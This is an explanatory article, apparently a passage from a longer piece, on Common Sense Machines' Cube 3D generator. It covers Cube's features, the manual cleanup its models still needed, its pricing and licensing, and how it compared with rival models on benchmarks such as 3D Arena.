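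Cube's spin is a form of view generation. The older guide's status messages for the next two stages, "training_preview" and "training_refine", suggest that Cube then fitted a new network to each object, as NeRF and DreamFusion do. A refinement lasting tens of minutes is consistent with that. So is the pixel alignment control, because a fitting process can balance fidelity to the uploaded picture against guidance from an image generator.

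The February 2024 model was probably closer to LRM, since it produced a textured object within seconds. A month later, CSM's *State of the art Image to 3D in seconds* (2024) compared a newer version with three public models. One of them, OpenLRM, is an open-source copy of LRM. Another, LGM, belongs to a line of successors that, according to *KaoLRM* (2026), predict Gaussian splats instead of radiance fields. Companies usually compare a product with others of its kind. None of this proves what CSM ran on its servers, and status messages in particular can remain in use after the software they described has been replaced.

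### February 2024: animation and a neural renderer

On 22 February 2024, CSM released an update, also called Cube 2.0, that sped up generation. With this release, CSM returned to its founders' original plan of building a simulator, using Cube's 3D assets as the parts.

Cube could now rig a humanoid character automatically. CSM advised users to upload a picture of the character in a T-pose, with both arms straight out, which keeps the arms from merging with the body in the mesh. Users could then apply a movement from a library or describe one in text, and Cube would animate the skeleton to match. The announcement covers only humanoids, so a dog or a chest with a hinged lid still needed a rig made by hand. It gives no figures for how often an animator had to correct the joints.

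The release also added a 3D canvas where users could combine meshes and animations with surroundings stored as Gaussian splats. CSM then passed the state of this scene to a diffusion model, which generated the final video in place of a conventional renderer. The scene determined which objects appeared, where they were and how they moved, while the model determined how they looked in the video.

CSM presented this as a middle ground between two kinds of game engine. An explicit engine, such as Unity or Unreal, runs on assets, rigs and written programs. CSM considered such engines flexible but hard to learn by gradient descent, the gradual error correction that trains neural networks. Changing one character in a program may do nothing or may break the game, so training often can't improve the program in small steps. An implicit engine is one large network trained on raw video and other recordings.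 It can handle a wide range of scenes, but a designer can't reliably specify that a certain door opens only with a certain key.

CSM hoped to get both control and realism by keeping an explicit 3D scene and using a neural network only to produce the picture. It expected such hybrids to help build AI that could "experiment, plan, and act".

Independent research supports part of this. In *Generative Rendering*, Cai, Ceylan and colleagues (2024) also note that 3D software gives direct control over shape, motion and camera, while video diffusion models are hard to steer. Their system uses a rough animated mesh to track which parts of one frame correspond to which parts of the next. It feeds that information into an existing image generator at several stages, which keeps the frames consistent as the character moves. So a diffusion model can follow a 3D scene, at least in short clips.

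CSM described its renderer as real-time, but said in the same announcement that it would power game engines in the future, "as the AI rendering engine gets faster". CSM did not give a frame rate. A game that draws 60 frames a second has under 17 milliseconds for each, and a diffusion model normally needs several passes to make one picture.

CSM listed physics, contact between meshes, and lighting as part of the gap between an asset and a simulation. The renderer also leaves much of that work undone. A diffusion model can draw a convincing crate in mid-fall, but other software has to calculate whether the crate falls, how fast, and what it hits. The announcement does not explain which part of the system would learn these physical rules.

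The diffusion model redraws the scene, so its picture may also differ from the underlying 3D state. A sword might appear to touch an opponent when the engine has recorded a miss. The mismatch is worse for robotics, where simulated images are useful because their labels match them exactly. If the renderer moves the edge of a cereal box by a few pixels, the mask and pose from the 3D scene are slightly wrong, and a vision system trained on them learns the error.

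CSM had trouble keeping even the simpler parts running. Its tutorial page later listed animation as "Under Maintenance".

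## 2024 and 2025: making generated models usable in games

By the spring of 2024, Cube could turn a drawing into a textured model that looked convincing when rotated on screen, but a game artist who opened it in Blender could still have hours of work left. CSM acknowledged this that October in *Generative Agents to Control 3D Tools and Beyond* (2024), which names retopology, UV editing and production-quality PBR textures as the hardest tasks in 3D work. Most of the tools CSM released in 2024 and 2025 addressed one of those tasks or the problem that a generated object usually comes out in one piece.

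### Why a good-looking mesh can fail

Most of the faults come from the way generators make a surface. Many generators first predict a field, which assigns every point in space a value showing whether it is inside the object. An algorithm called marching cubes then places triangles along the boundary. The field does not distinguish between parts. Where the lid of a chest rests on the box, the points on both sides of the join are inside the object, so the algorithm puts no surface between them and the lid is fused to the box. To make the chest open, an artist has to cut the lid free and model the interior, which the generator did not make.

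*Efficient Part-level 3D Object Generation* (2025) explains that generating the parts separately is difficult because objects have different numbers of parts, while these generators usually store every object in a code of fixed length.

The triangles also follow the grid instead of the object. A flat lid gets about as many per square centimetre as a carved lion's head, and no continuous rows run around a character's elbow. In Meta's *AssetGen*, the raw mesh comes from a grid with 512 cells along each side and has about a million faces. Some of them may lie inside the object, where they are invisible but still use up polygons and texture space and can cause trouble in rigging. Meta's software traces lines of sight from 512 viewpoints around the model and deletes the faces that no line reaches, unless they clearly continue the outer surface into a fold.

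Marching cubes also produces a mesh without a UV map, and the colours a generator adds may include lighting from the original picture. These faults don't show in a picture of the object, so a model can look good in a gallery and still be unusable in a game.

### Four objects, timed

CSM's tutorials on finishing Cube models give timings for a pop character and a yellow monster, as well as for the axe and the stone sculpture. The last column below adds up the steps and counts one hour for Cube.

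| Object | AI stage (Cube) | Geometry | Textures | Total as CSM gives it | Total with the AI hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone sculpture | 1 h or more | 40 min | 47 min | 2.2 h | 2 h 27 min |
| Pop character | 1 h or more | 4 h 15 min | 2 h 25 min | 6.6 h | 7 h 40 min |
| Axe | 1 h or more | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 30 min | 6.1 h | 7 h 10 min |
| Yellow monster | 1 h or more | 5 h 31 min | 1 h 10 min | 6.6 h | 7 h 41 min |

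CSM's totals for the character, the axe and the monster exclude the time in Cube. The sculpture's total of 2.2 hours seems to include it, because the other steps take only 1 hour 27 minutes, but adding a full hour for Cube gives 2.45 hours. The split between geometry and textures is also imprecise, since the sculpture's 40 minutes of "geometry" include 27 minutes of retexturing, texture cleanup and baking.

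CSM reported "drastic improvements" over working without its tools and said it was collecting quantitative data. The timings show how much handwork remained after Cube had finished, but they can't show how much time Cube saved, because nobody in these notes made the same axe from scratch.

Sculpting took nearly 40 per cent of the handwork on both the monster and the character. The monster's artist removed the claws that Cube had generated, spent half an hour building new ones and another half-hour on a tail, and then sculpted for 2 hours 40 minutes. Retopology and UV mapping together took 45 minutes on the character and an hour on the monster. Fully automating those two jobs would have saved the character's artist about a ninth of the handwork. Reducing most of the rest would have required better shapes and textures from the generator.

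### UV maps

On 31 May 2024, CSM announced "AI-Generated Assets with Human-like UVs". Conventional tools tend to cut a surface into too many pieces, because each extra cut reduces stretching.

An artist who wants to paint a scar across a character's cheek then has to find which fragments contain the cheek. *ArtUV*, a research paper on the same problem, describes a system that uses one model to predict where an artist would cut, then flattens the pieces in a separate stage.

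Larger companies still relied on conventional tools for some of this work. According to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Generates UVs Using Blender's Tool*, Meta's texture generator used Blender's automatic unwrapping on objects that lacked a suitable UV map. Meta then discarded any object the tool unwrapped badly, which is workable for research data but not for a customer who needs the particular chest they uploaded.

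CSM offered UV remapping as an editing tool in Cube. CSM's *Stylized Multimodal 3D Generation* describes the usual workflow: generate the object whole or in parts, retexture it, remap the UVs, and assemble the parts in Blender or a similar program.

That order limited the tool's value. A UV map fits only one set of polygons, so an artist who rebuilds the mesh has to make a new map. All four artists in CSM's notes rebuilt their meshes after leaving Cube and then made new UV maps, which took between 3 and 30 minutes. Automatic UV mapping saves more time when the mesh is already light and clean.

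### Baked and PBR textures

The shadows and highlights in Cube's "baked" textures cause trouble in a game, because the engine adds its own lighting on top of them.

Suppose the chest's wood reflects 60 per cent of the light that reaches it, and one side was in half-shadow in the original picture. That side has a brightness of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the picture, and a baked texture stores 0.3 as the colour of the wood. If the game's torch also leaves that side in half-light, the engine halves the value again and draws it at 0.15 instead of the correct 0.3. If the player moves the torch to light that side fully, the engine draws it at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

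Removing the old shadow requires working out how much of the darkness comes from the wood itself and how much from the lighting, the same ambiguity as in inverse graphics. *AssetGen* describes one way to prepare a texture generator for this. Meta rendered its training objects both under lighting that was often strong and directional and under soft, even light, so that the model could handle either kind of picture.

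According to CSM's documentation, Cube's PBR option produced a "better" colour image, meaning it held less of the original lighting, and also supplied maps of roughness and metallic quality. A baked texture has no such maps, so it can only show a glint painted in one fixed place.

Cube also had a retexturing tool, which the artists used for 5 minutes on the sculpture and 10 on the axe to sharpen the surface. The sculpture's artist still had to make normal and height maps in a separate program, clean up their seams and spend 17 minutes in Substance Painter. The character took almost two and a half hours in Substance Painter. The notes are undated, so some of this work may come from before CSM's later texture models.

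### Retopology: Swift and Precision

For a time, CSM dealt with heavy meshes by giving users instructions for fixing them. *Retopology and Baking Textures* acknowledges that Cube's meshes might not be "as low-poly as required" and explains how to reduce them in Blender. The user copies the mesh, simplifies the copy by hand or with an add-on called Quad Remesher, and gives it a new UV map. The user then makes a third mesh, slightly inflated so that it encloses the original, and Blender starts from this mesh when it searches for the original's surface to transfer the colours. This is routine for an experienced artist, but CSM had promised in Cube's FAQ that newcomers needed no knowledge of 3D software.

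CSM later sold two models that did the rebuilding, Swift and Precision. CSM's *Retopology* describes Swift as the fast option, for phones and low-polygon games, and Precision as the option for complex objects that need detailed, clean meshes. Both accepted any 3D model and could return triangles or quads. The documentation does not explain how they worked.

The conventional method is to merge neighbouring vertices one pair at a time, starting with the pairs that matter least. For each possible merger, the software calculates

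$$E(v) = \sum_i (n_i \cdot v + d_i)^2$$

where $v$ is the position of the merged vertex and each $n_i$ and $d_i$ describe the plane of one of the faces around the original pair. Each term is the squared distance from the new vertex to one of those planes. In the middle of a flat lid, all the faces lie in the same plane, so $E$ is zero and the merger costs nothing. At a corner, a vertex that ends up 2 millimetres away from one of the planes adds 4 to the total. The flat areas therefore lose their triangles first and the corners survive.

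*AssetGen* reports that Meta's engineers used an improved version of the method to reduce 200 generated meshes to about 5,000 faces each, taking under half a second per mesh on average. The professional 3D program Houdini took 14.6 seconds, and its results matched the original shapes less closely by most measures.

But the formula doesn't account for rows of polygons, so it can produce a light mesh that creases at the elbow. Some newer research models generate the faces directly, one after another, much as a language model generates words, and can learn an artist's layout from examples. CSM described Precision as "clean", which suggests that it aimed at layout as well as polygon count, but the company gave no measurements of how well either model did.

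In May 2025, Common Sense Machines offered AI retopology only to companies with custom contracts. By August, even the free plan included Swift, but businesses still needed an enterprise contract to call the retopology models from their own software. That contract allowed five jobs at a time.

### Image-to-Kit

On 28 May 2025, CSM released a tool that divided an object into parts before generating it. CSM's *Image-to-Kit* (2025) says generated models were hard to animate partly because each was a single "monolithic mesh". It adds that concept art makes the problem worse, because characters are drawn in unusual poses, with parts of them hidden.

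Given a drawing of a knight holding a shield in front of one hand, the software has to identify parts such as the helmet, the breastplate and the shield. CSM probably used Segment Anything Model 2 for this, a free model from Meta that identifies which pixels belong to each object. Meta (2025) had reported four weeks earlier that CSM was using it to separate a picture into components and make a 3D model of each. Kulkarni told Meta that open models were "almost like an extended massive research team that we can't afford".

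Separating the pixels leaves gaps. The shield covers the knight's hand, so the cut-out arm ends at the wrist, and the software has to infer a hand of the right size in a grip that would hold a shield. CSM did not publish its method for this, but *PartGen*, a paper by Chen, Shapovalov and colleagues, describes a comparable one. The system generates several views of the object, divides them into parts and fills in what is hidden in each part. It uses the whole object as context when filling in each part, which helps the finished parts fit together. The games platform Roblox also has a part-based model, called CubePart.

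CSM's software also checked that the parts were spatially consistent. It tried several ways of dividing the picture into parts, such as treating the knight's hood as part of the cloak or as a separate piece, and kept the set that matched the picture best. Cube then generated a mesh for each part.

CSM compared this to the way language models solve harder problems by using more computation on each answer. A customer could in principle pay for a longer search and get a better kit, but CSM fixed the amount of computation because a very detailed object could take several minutes on a graphics chip.

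Working in parts also gives finer detail, for a simple reason. Suppose a generator stores every shape on a grid with 256 cells along each side. (CSM did not publish its figure.) Across a figure 2 metres tall, each cell measures

$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{mm}}{256} \approx 7.8\ \text{mm}$$

A finger 15 millimetres wide is then about two cells across, too few to show a knuckle or a fingernail. If the generator makes a 20-centimetre hand separately, the same 256 cells measure 0.78 millimetres each and the finger is about 19 cells across. Generating the whole figure at once at that resolution would take ten times as many cells in each direction, or a thousand times as many in total.

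The extra cells add no information. If the figure fills a picture 1,024 pixels high, the hand is only about 100 pixels long, and each pixel spans roughly 2 millimetres. The model fills in any smaller detail from what it has learned about hands. That hardly matters for an anonymous foot soldier, but an artist with an approved design for a ring or a tattoo would have to supply a close-up.

### Putting the parts together

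The parts of a generated knight still have to be assembled. Because each part gets its own grid, a hand and a torso can come out the same size. Someone then has to find the right scale, position and orientation, a total of seven numbers per part.

Users had already been doing this by hand. CSM's *Use ChatGPT To Create Ideal Part Layouts for Image to 3D* suggests asking ChatGPT to draw an object's main parts laid out on a sheet. The user outlines each part in Cube, generates the meshes, downloads them one at a time and assembles them in Blender. Merging the parts of the pop character took its artist 45 minutes. Image-to-Kit removed the need for the sheet and the outlining, and CSM also promised an assembled mesh when it announced the feature. But CSM warned in its developer documentation, *Image to Kit*, that "the parts need to be assembled manually".

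Automatic assembly is difficult because there is often more than one right answer. The four legs of a table can swap places, and a round shield can face any way up. *Assembler*, a 2025 research paper, generates an arrangement instead of predicting a single answer. A model that predicts one position for each of two identical legs can average the possible positions and put both legs in the middle of the table, just as averaging could turn the back of a toaster grey. *Assembler* also describes each arrangement by a few points on the parts' surfaces, so the model works with actual shapes as well as abstract numbers for position and angle.

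CSM soon added a setting called "Parts with Auto-assembly". The tutorial menu on its page *Get started with AI retexturing* listed the setting by July 2025. According to CSM's *Single Image to Parts-based AI Retopology*, the user uploads one picture, chooses the setting and receives a complete mesh whose parts are still separate. The user then sends the mesh to Swift, chooses triangles or quads and waits a few minutes. CSM made this available to all Cube users.

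The wooden chest would then have a light mesh and a lid that an animation bone can lift. The user still has to add the bone, and CSM gave no figure for how often the parts were in the right places. It advised users unhappy with the result to run the same picture a few more times.

The artists' notes also don't include an object made this way. If the finer detail was good enough, it could have reduced the hours of sculpting, which would have saved more time than the assembly itself.

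### Agents for Blender and other tools

CSM had also tried to automate artists' use of existing software. In its October 2024 announcement, it argued that generators learn only from finished models, while production work consists of a long series of actions. A session in the retopology program TopoGun, for example, is a stream of screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes. Hardly anyone had collected such recordings for training.

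CSM presented an app for Windows and Mac that recorded a person at work, trained an agent on the recording on CSM's servers and then let the agent carry out the task alone. The agent divided a goal into smaller goals and turned each into clicks and keystrokes. CSM planned to start with retopology, UV mapping and PBR textures, and to train the agent partly by reinforcement learning, Kulkarni's field at DeepMind.

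CSM acknowledged a problem with the plan. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and it is hard to write a formula that measures how well a mesh is laid out. The session also takes hours, so it is hard to tell which of several thousand clicks caused a poor result. CSM said it would publish a test set for TopoGun retopology so that other researchers could work on the task.

An agent that can control a mouse can also operate sensitive websites, such as a bank's. CSM said it screened written instructions, checked recorded workflows for malicious steps and offered a separate virtual Windows machine for the agent to work in. It also promised users a share of the revenue when other people used their recorded skills.

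People could join a waiting list for the app, but it is unclear how far it progressed. CSM's August 2025 price list, *A plan for every 3D creator & developer*, includes retopology and PBR textures as ordinary models but no agent that controls a mouse.

The agent tool on that list, which worked through code, was free software that CSM released on 18 April 2025. It connected Cube to Blender using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to operate other programs. In *Text to 4D Worlds with Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), CSM gives improved AI coding as a reason for the timing. A year earlier, CSM had regarded conventional game engines as hard for neural networks to learn because they run on written programs, but language models could now write such programs.

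Cube supplied the objects, Blender held the scene, and a language model in a program such as Cursor or Claude Desktop turned the user's request into commands for Blender. In the sample request in CSM's *Text to 4D Worlds*, the user asks for a table made in Blender, a chair from CSM next to it, and a line of shiny metallic lettering above the chair.

The software retrieved an existing chair because generating one during the conversation would have kept the user waiting. It searched the user's own Cube models first, then a public collection. Animation, still limited to humanoids, also relied on existing material. A user could ask for a robot to dance, but the movement came from a fixed library. The fourth dimension in the title is time, which in this release was limited to these stock movements.

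### Prices and ownership

By August 2025, CSM had five plans. Customers paid in credits, and each tool used a set number of them.

| Plan | Price per month | Credits | Cost per credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkerer | free | 10 in all | none |
| Maker | $20 | 100 a month | 20 cents |
| Creative Pro | $60 | 400 a month | 15 cents |
| Prime | $111 | 1,000 a month | 11 cents |
| Enterprise | by contract | by contract | by contract |

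CSM advertised the Maker plan as providing about 100 generations a month, which was true for plain shapes at 1 credit each. A model with PBR textures cost 6 credits and a Swift retopology another 6, so the same $20 bought eight models with both, at $2.40 each. Precision retopology cost between 10 and 28 credits. These prices were still small compared with the cost of the six or more hours an artist had needed for three of the four timed objects.

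CSM changed its prices as it added features. In June, PBR models cost 3 credits and Swift cost 10, according to an earlier version of *A plan for every 3D creator & developer*. Image-to-Kit cost 8 credits plus a charge for each part, so a knight in 12 basic parts cost 20. By August, the same knight cost 12 credits.

A customer's rights to a generated model depended on the plan. According to CSM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, models from the free plan were under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them if they credit the maker. Models from the paid plans were private and belonged to the customer. Meshy, a rival, had the same arrangement, according to its *Can I use my generated assets for commercial projects?* A studio could hardly build a game on characters that competitors were free to reuse, so the licence terms gave professionals a reason to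 pay even if ten credits were enough for them.

A customer could own a generated model under a contract with CSM without holding copyright in it. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI, do I own any of the outputs?* explains that in the United States only a human author can hold copyright, and that the Copyright Office does not count prompting alone as authorship. A customer who typed "wooden chest" and downloaded the result might therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. An artist who uploaded an original drawing and then spent hours sculpting the mesh would have a much stronger claim to copyright.

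CSM's *Terms & Conditions* (2024) also allowed the company to use customers' models to improve its service. For everyone outside the enterprise plan, Cube's Base and Turbo shape models incorporated Tencent's Hunyuan 3D 2.0, and the terms required anyone who distributed work made with these shape models to include a copy of Tencent's licence. The page is dated September 2024, but Tencent released Hunyuan 3D 2.0 in January 2025, so CSM must have added the clause about Tencent's model later.

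Enterprise customers could use CSM's own technology without that condition. Individual subscribers who chose Base or Turbo paid CSM for shapes that came at least partly from a competitor's model.

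## How the company's models compared with rivals by the time of the sale

In spring 2025, CSM's Cube narrowly led the largest public vote on 3D generators, in which people chose the models they liked best. CSM does not appear to have published any measurement of how accurate its shapes were, and no public comparison seems to cover the last months before the sale.

### CSM's own evidence

CSM first published a comparison with rivals in March 2024, to promote a new version of its fast model. It ran more than 100 test pictures through that model and three public ones, TripoSR, LGM and OpenLRM. CSM recruited three evaluators, who watched videos of the four results spinning for each picture, in shuffled order, and picked the best. CSM reported that they picked its model's result 40.3 per cent of the time.

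If the evaluators had picked at random, each model would have received about 25 per cent of the choices. With 300 or more choices, CSM's lead was probably not luck. But CSM had chosen the pictures, the evaluators and the rival models, and the evaluators preferred a free model over CSM's three times in five. They also judged videos, which don't show the underlying mesh.

On 3 March 2025, CSM (2025) announced that it ranked first in 3D Arena, an independent voting site on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. CSM also said that Google Cloud provided Cube's computing infrastructure, so Google was already supplying CSM ten months before buying it.

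Dylan Ebert of Hugging Face launched the arena in June 2024. Ebert (2025) explains in *3D Arena* that visitors log in and see two anonymous 3D models made from the same picture. They can turn the models, zoom in and switch to a wireframe view before voting for one. Every 3D generator works from the same 100 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, which Ebert made with an image generator and selected by hand. CSM's announcement described the arena as a test of texture, geometry and spatial relationships, but Ebert deliberately gave voters almost no guidance on what to look for.

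By 30 May 2025, 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes on 19 entries. The site converts votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which every entry starts at 1200 and the winner of each contest gains points. If one entry is $d$ points above another, its expected share of their contests is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

These were some of the standings on that date:

| Rank | Entry | Rating | Contests won | Format |
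|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CSM's Cube | 1405 | 83.3% | splats |
| 2 | TRELLIS (Microsoft) | 1384 | 80.1% | splats |
| 3 | Strawberrry (anonymous) | 1382 | 80.9% | mesh |
| 4 | Strawb3rry (anonymous) | 1370 | 79.4% | mesh |
| 5 | TRELLIS (Microsoft) | 1306 | 67.0% | mesh |
| 7 | Hunyuan3D-2 (Tencent) | 1298 | 65.5% | mesh |
| 9 | Meshy | 1243 | 58.1% | mesh |
| 16 | LGM | 1100 | 32.7% | splats |
| 17 | TripoSR | 1089 | 31.4% | mesh |

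CSM's 83.3 per cent win rate includes wins over weak entries. It led TRELLIS by 21 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53 per cent against that model.

Cube's entry also benefited from being shown as splats. TRELLIS appears twice because the same model can produce either splats or a mesh, and voters rated the splats 78 points higher. Ebert attributes the gap to the site's display, which shows splats in bright, fixed colours and meshes under simulated lighting. As a rough correction, subtracting 78 points from CSM's rating would leave it at 1327, behind both anonymous meshes and just ahead of the TRELLIS mesh.

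The field was also incomplete. A file list from about February 2025 in *3d-arena*, which Ebert posted under the user name dylanebert, shows that Meshy's results had not changed for eight months. CSM joined soon afterwards, so its new model was probably competing with a mid-2024 version of Meshy. Two other commercial rivals, Rodin and Tripo's paid service, had no entries under their own names. Two of the three models that CSM had beaten in its 2024 test were now near the bottom.

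When a reader complained that the paper left out strong rivals, Ebert replied that the arena now included Tencent's Hunyuan3D-2.1 and a separate vote on topology. File dates in *3d-arena* suggest that the topology vote began around July 2025. An undated Hugging Face post, evidently written after that, ranks CSM first for appearance, ahead of TRELLIS. The top three for topology were Hunyuan3D-2, TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2.1. CSM may not have been eligible for the topology ranking, because splats have no polygons to judge.

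That is the last known ranking to include CSM. CSM posted nothing more about rankings on its blog before the sale.

### Measuring a 3D model

Testing accuracy requires a correct shape to compare with. The most common measure is the Chamfer distance, for which software scatters points over the generated surface and the true one, then finds how far each point is from the nearest point on the other surface. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cue3D*, define it as

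$$\mathrm{CD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} \lVert p - q \rVert + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{q \in Q} \min_{p \in P} \lVert q - p \rVert$$

where $P$ holds the $n$ generated points and $Q$ the $m$ true ones.

Suppose four points represent the true chest: three along the lid, 10 centimetres apart, and one on a handle 6 centimetres above the middle of the lid. A generator reproduces the three lid points but omits the handle. Every generated point coincides with a true one, so the first half of the formula is zero. The true points are 0, 0, 0 and 6 centimetres from the nearest generated point, an average of 1.5, and half of that is 0.75 centimetres. Measuring only from the generated points to the true ones would not have detected the missing handle.

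But a chest with its handle and a slightly lumpy surface, where every point is 0.75 centimetres out of place, gets the same score. An artist could smooth the lumps much faster than they could model a handle. The formula also doesn't measure topology. It uses only points, so a mesh with orderly rows of quads gets the same score as a tangle of triangles that covers the same surface.

The software also has to line up the two shapes before measuring them. When Meshy tested its Meshy 7 model in August 2026, it let the software move, turn and resize each result but not stretch it along one axis. Stretching would have hidden the fault that Fabbaloo's reviewer found in CSM's toaster.

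Other measures compare images of the generated object and the true one from the same viewpoints, either pixel by pixel or with a neural network trained to recognise visual features. These measures test colour as well as shape, but they can miss large errors in depth. On scanned household objects, Li and colleagues found that TRELLIS barely beat an older model, InstantMesh, on a standard pixel score, 19.9 to 19.0, although InstantMesh's Chamfer distance was 38 per cent larger.

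People notice faults that these formulas miss, such as a face that looks wrong, but they are easily swayed by presentation. In Ebert's data, textured models scored 144 points higher on average than untextured ones.

Voters also disliked the one entry designed for clean topology. It used another model, MeshAnything, to rebuild InstantMesh's output, usually with fewer than 1,000 polygons. InstantMesh won 63.8 per cent of its contests, but the rebuilt version won only 19.2 per cent. Lost detail probably explains some of the drop, but a studio making a phone game might still have preferred the lighter mesh. CSM's first place is therefore weak evidence of the quality of Swift and Precision, its own retopology models.

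### The clues in a picture

Li and colleagues also tested which features of a picture generators depend on by changing one feature at a time and measuring how much the Chamfer distance grew. They didn't test CSM's models, but the seven public models they tested cover the main methods that Cube might have used.

Shading, the gradual change in brightness across a surface, mattered more than texture. When the researchers replaced the objects' textures with checkerboards, random noise or plain grey but kept the shading correct, TRELLIS, Hunyuan3D-2 and SF3D performed almost as well as before. Removing the shading made every model perform worse.

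Widening the cut-out around an object, without changing the object itself, also made most models' results much worse, though TRELLIS still did fairly well. CSM's advice to mark outlines by hand was therefore sensible.

All seven models did poorly on unfamiliar shapes. When Li and colleagues tested the models on random assemblies of simple solids, TRELLIS's Chamfer distance roughly doubled. Even replacing about an eighth of a household object with a piece of another object raised Hunyuan3D-2's error by almost half.

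Models that predict a shape in one pass gave the strange objects smooth, averaged backs, while those that first generate several views produced views that didn't match. TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2 tended to make asymmetrical objects symmetrical. These mistakes are a problem for concept artists, who often invent creatures and machines.

Line drawings, which CSM encouraged its customers to upload, were also difficult because they contain no shading. InstantMesh's error rose from 54.5 to 66.1 (in thousandths of a unit) when the researchers gave it line drawings instead of full pictures. Adding shading with an image generator beforehand reduced the error to 59.4. The same step reduced TRELLIS's error only from 51.3 to 50.0.

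### Meta's SAM 3D

Meta released SAM 3D in November 2025, two months before Google bought CSM. The model needed training examples that matched photographs to 3D shapes in order to work on ordinary photographs, and very few existed. Most people cannot build a 3D mesh, but Chen and colleagues realised that non-experts can usually tell which of several meshes looks most like the object in a photograph.

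Meta's annotators therefore chose among six to ten candidates for each object, drawn from a library of existing 3D models and from generators, including early versions of SAM 3D. An annotator compared two candidates at a time, replacing the worse one with the next until one remained, which took 80 seconds on average. The annotator then graded the winner. If it was good enough, it became a training example, and another annotator placed it in the scene at the right size and angle. Meta also used the losing candidates, training the model to prefer the winners over them.

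When every candidate was bad, Meta sent a small share of the hardest cases to professional artists. Meta also tried generating 50 candidates for each object that had failed and using another model to narrow the choice, which produced an acceptable candidate for 86.8 per cent of those objects.

As SAM 3D improved, it supplied better candidates and eventually produced about 80 per cent of the data that annotators approved. The project collected 3.14 million shapes and more than 7 million comparisons. Cube's users had made a similar choice among four spins, but Common Sense Machines, with about a dozen people, could hardly have paid for annotation on Meta's scale.

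For testing, Meta had artists model 1,000 objects from photographs, ranging from clothing to ski lifts and churches. Each mesh had to match the visible part of the object exactly, and took between five minutes and more than five hours to make. The artists guessed the hidden parts, so the reference meshes partly reflect their judgment. SAM 3D's Chamfer distance on this set was 0.040, less than half the 0.084 of the next-best model, TripoSG. In separate tests on real photographs, people preferred its objects to those of rivals by about five to one, and its complete scenes by six to one.

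Chen and colleagues did not include CSM in their comparison, and SAM 3D's advantage was mostly on cluttered photographs. They also tested SAM 3D on 3D Arena's pictures of isolated objects, which are closer to what Cube's customers uploaded. On those pictures, it scored slightly higher than its rivals on one automatic measure of how well a shape matches its picture, and slightly lower than TripoSG on another. Its large lead on photographs therefore does not show that it would have beaten Cube on a character drawing.

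Rankings can change greatly with the type of picture. *A Semi-Automated Framework for 3D Reconstruction of Medieval Manuscript Miniatures* (2026) reports 3,686 comparisons by 26 volunteers, who judged untextured shapes made from painted figures. TripoSR, which had ranked 17th of 19 in the arena, won 70.8 per cent of its comparisons on one of the two collections, ahead of SAM 3D with 56.9 per cent and TRELLIS with 38.3 per cent.

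### Free models and paid services

By late 2025, some of CSM's strongest competitors were open-weight models that anyone could download and run for free, including TRELLIS and several versions of Hunyuan3D. TRELLIS became the arena's highest-ranked open model in December 2024 (dylanebert, 2024).

Both models learn a compact code for 3D shapes and generate it directly with diffusion, instead of building a shape from generated views. They had the lowest shape errors of the seven models in *Cue3D*. The errors of OpenLRM and LGM, two of CSM's rivals from 2024, were about twice as large.

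*UniLat3D* (September 2025) describes a new model that generates a set of splats in eight seconds on a single A100 chip. In a four-way test much like CSM's in 2024, 19 people gave the model over 35 per cent of their votes, putting it ahead of Hunyuan3D-2.1. Microsoft released TRELLIS.2 late in the year. There seems to be no public test comparing either model with CSM's.

CSM also relied on open models, using Hunyuan 3D 2.0 in some versions of Cube. It did not disclose which model produced its arena entry, so it is unclear how much CSM's own technology contributed to that first place.

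Comparisons with paid services are even more limited. Meshy probably ranks low in the arena because its entry is old. The Chinese company ByteDance later tested its own generator against rivals including Tripo and Rodin, and recruited 60 people with 3D modelling experience as judges. *Seed3D 2.0* (2026) reports that the judges preferred ByteDance's untextured shapes to those of Tripo 3.0 in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, Rodin Gen2 in 89.6 per cent and Hunyuan3D-3.1 in only 55.2 per cent. They also preferred them to those of ByteDance's own previous model in 98.3 per cent, so a ranking can go out of date within one release. This test did not include CSM either.

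Larger training datasets contributed to this progress. Tencent trained versions of a later model on datasets of different sizes, and *Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0* (2026) reports that people's preference rate rose from 8.4 to 57.5 per cent as the dataset grew almost 17-fold. A small company would struggle to keep up with such growth using only its own resources.

Rivals were also working on meshes that games could use. Scenario's *Comparing Generative 3D Models*, a help page for a service that offers several generators, recommends a preview version of Tripo P2 for clean topology, with optional quads and up to 50,000 faces. Tripo AI argues in a sponsored article, *The Teapot Test, Reimagined* (2026), that the real test of a 3D model is whether it works after import into a game engine. Tripo was advertising its own products, but such a test would have shown much more about Cube than the arena did.

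In mid-2025, CSM seems to have been among the best at making a single object look good on screen, about level with a free model from Microsoft. There is no good evidence that it was ahead in shape or topology, or that it still led in appearance when Google bought it.

### Naming the parts

CSM may have had a stronger claim to originality in generating objects as separate parts, a feature it introduced with Image-to-Kit in May 2025. A year later, Roblox's CubePart gave developers more control over the parts. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CubePart* that a game's code depends on particular parts. A script that opens a treasure chest has to rotate a piece called "lid", so it can't use a kit that divides the chest into front and back halves.

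With CubePart, the developer describes the object in words and lists the parts it should have. One model generates the complete shape, and a second generates a separate mesh for each listed part. The second model processes all the parts together so that neighbouring pieces fit. Each stage takes a few seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip. By changing the list, a developer can give the same car doors that open in one game and a bonnet that lifts in another. Because the list is text, it can include parts that a picture would hide, such as the tail of an animal seen from the front, whereas Image-to-Kit had to work out the parts from the picture.

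Training this system required objects with named parts. Roblox collected 462,000 objects, more than 11 times as many as the largest comparable collection, with 2.02 million parts in total. Artists had already built most of these objects in pieces, but they had often used too many pieces and named them inconsistently. Roblox's software drew each object from 14 angles with a number on every piece. OpenAI's GPT-5 then grouped and named the pieces, so that a rim, a tyre and a hub might become "front left wheel".

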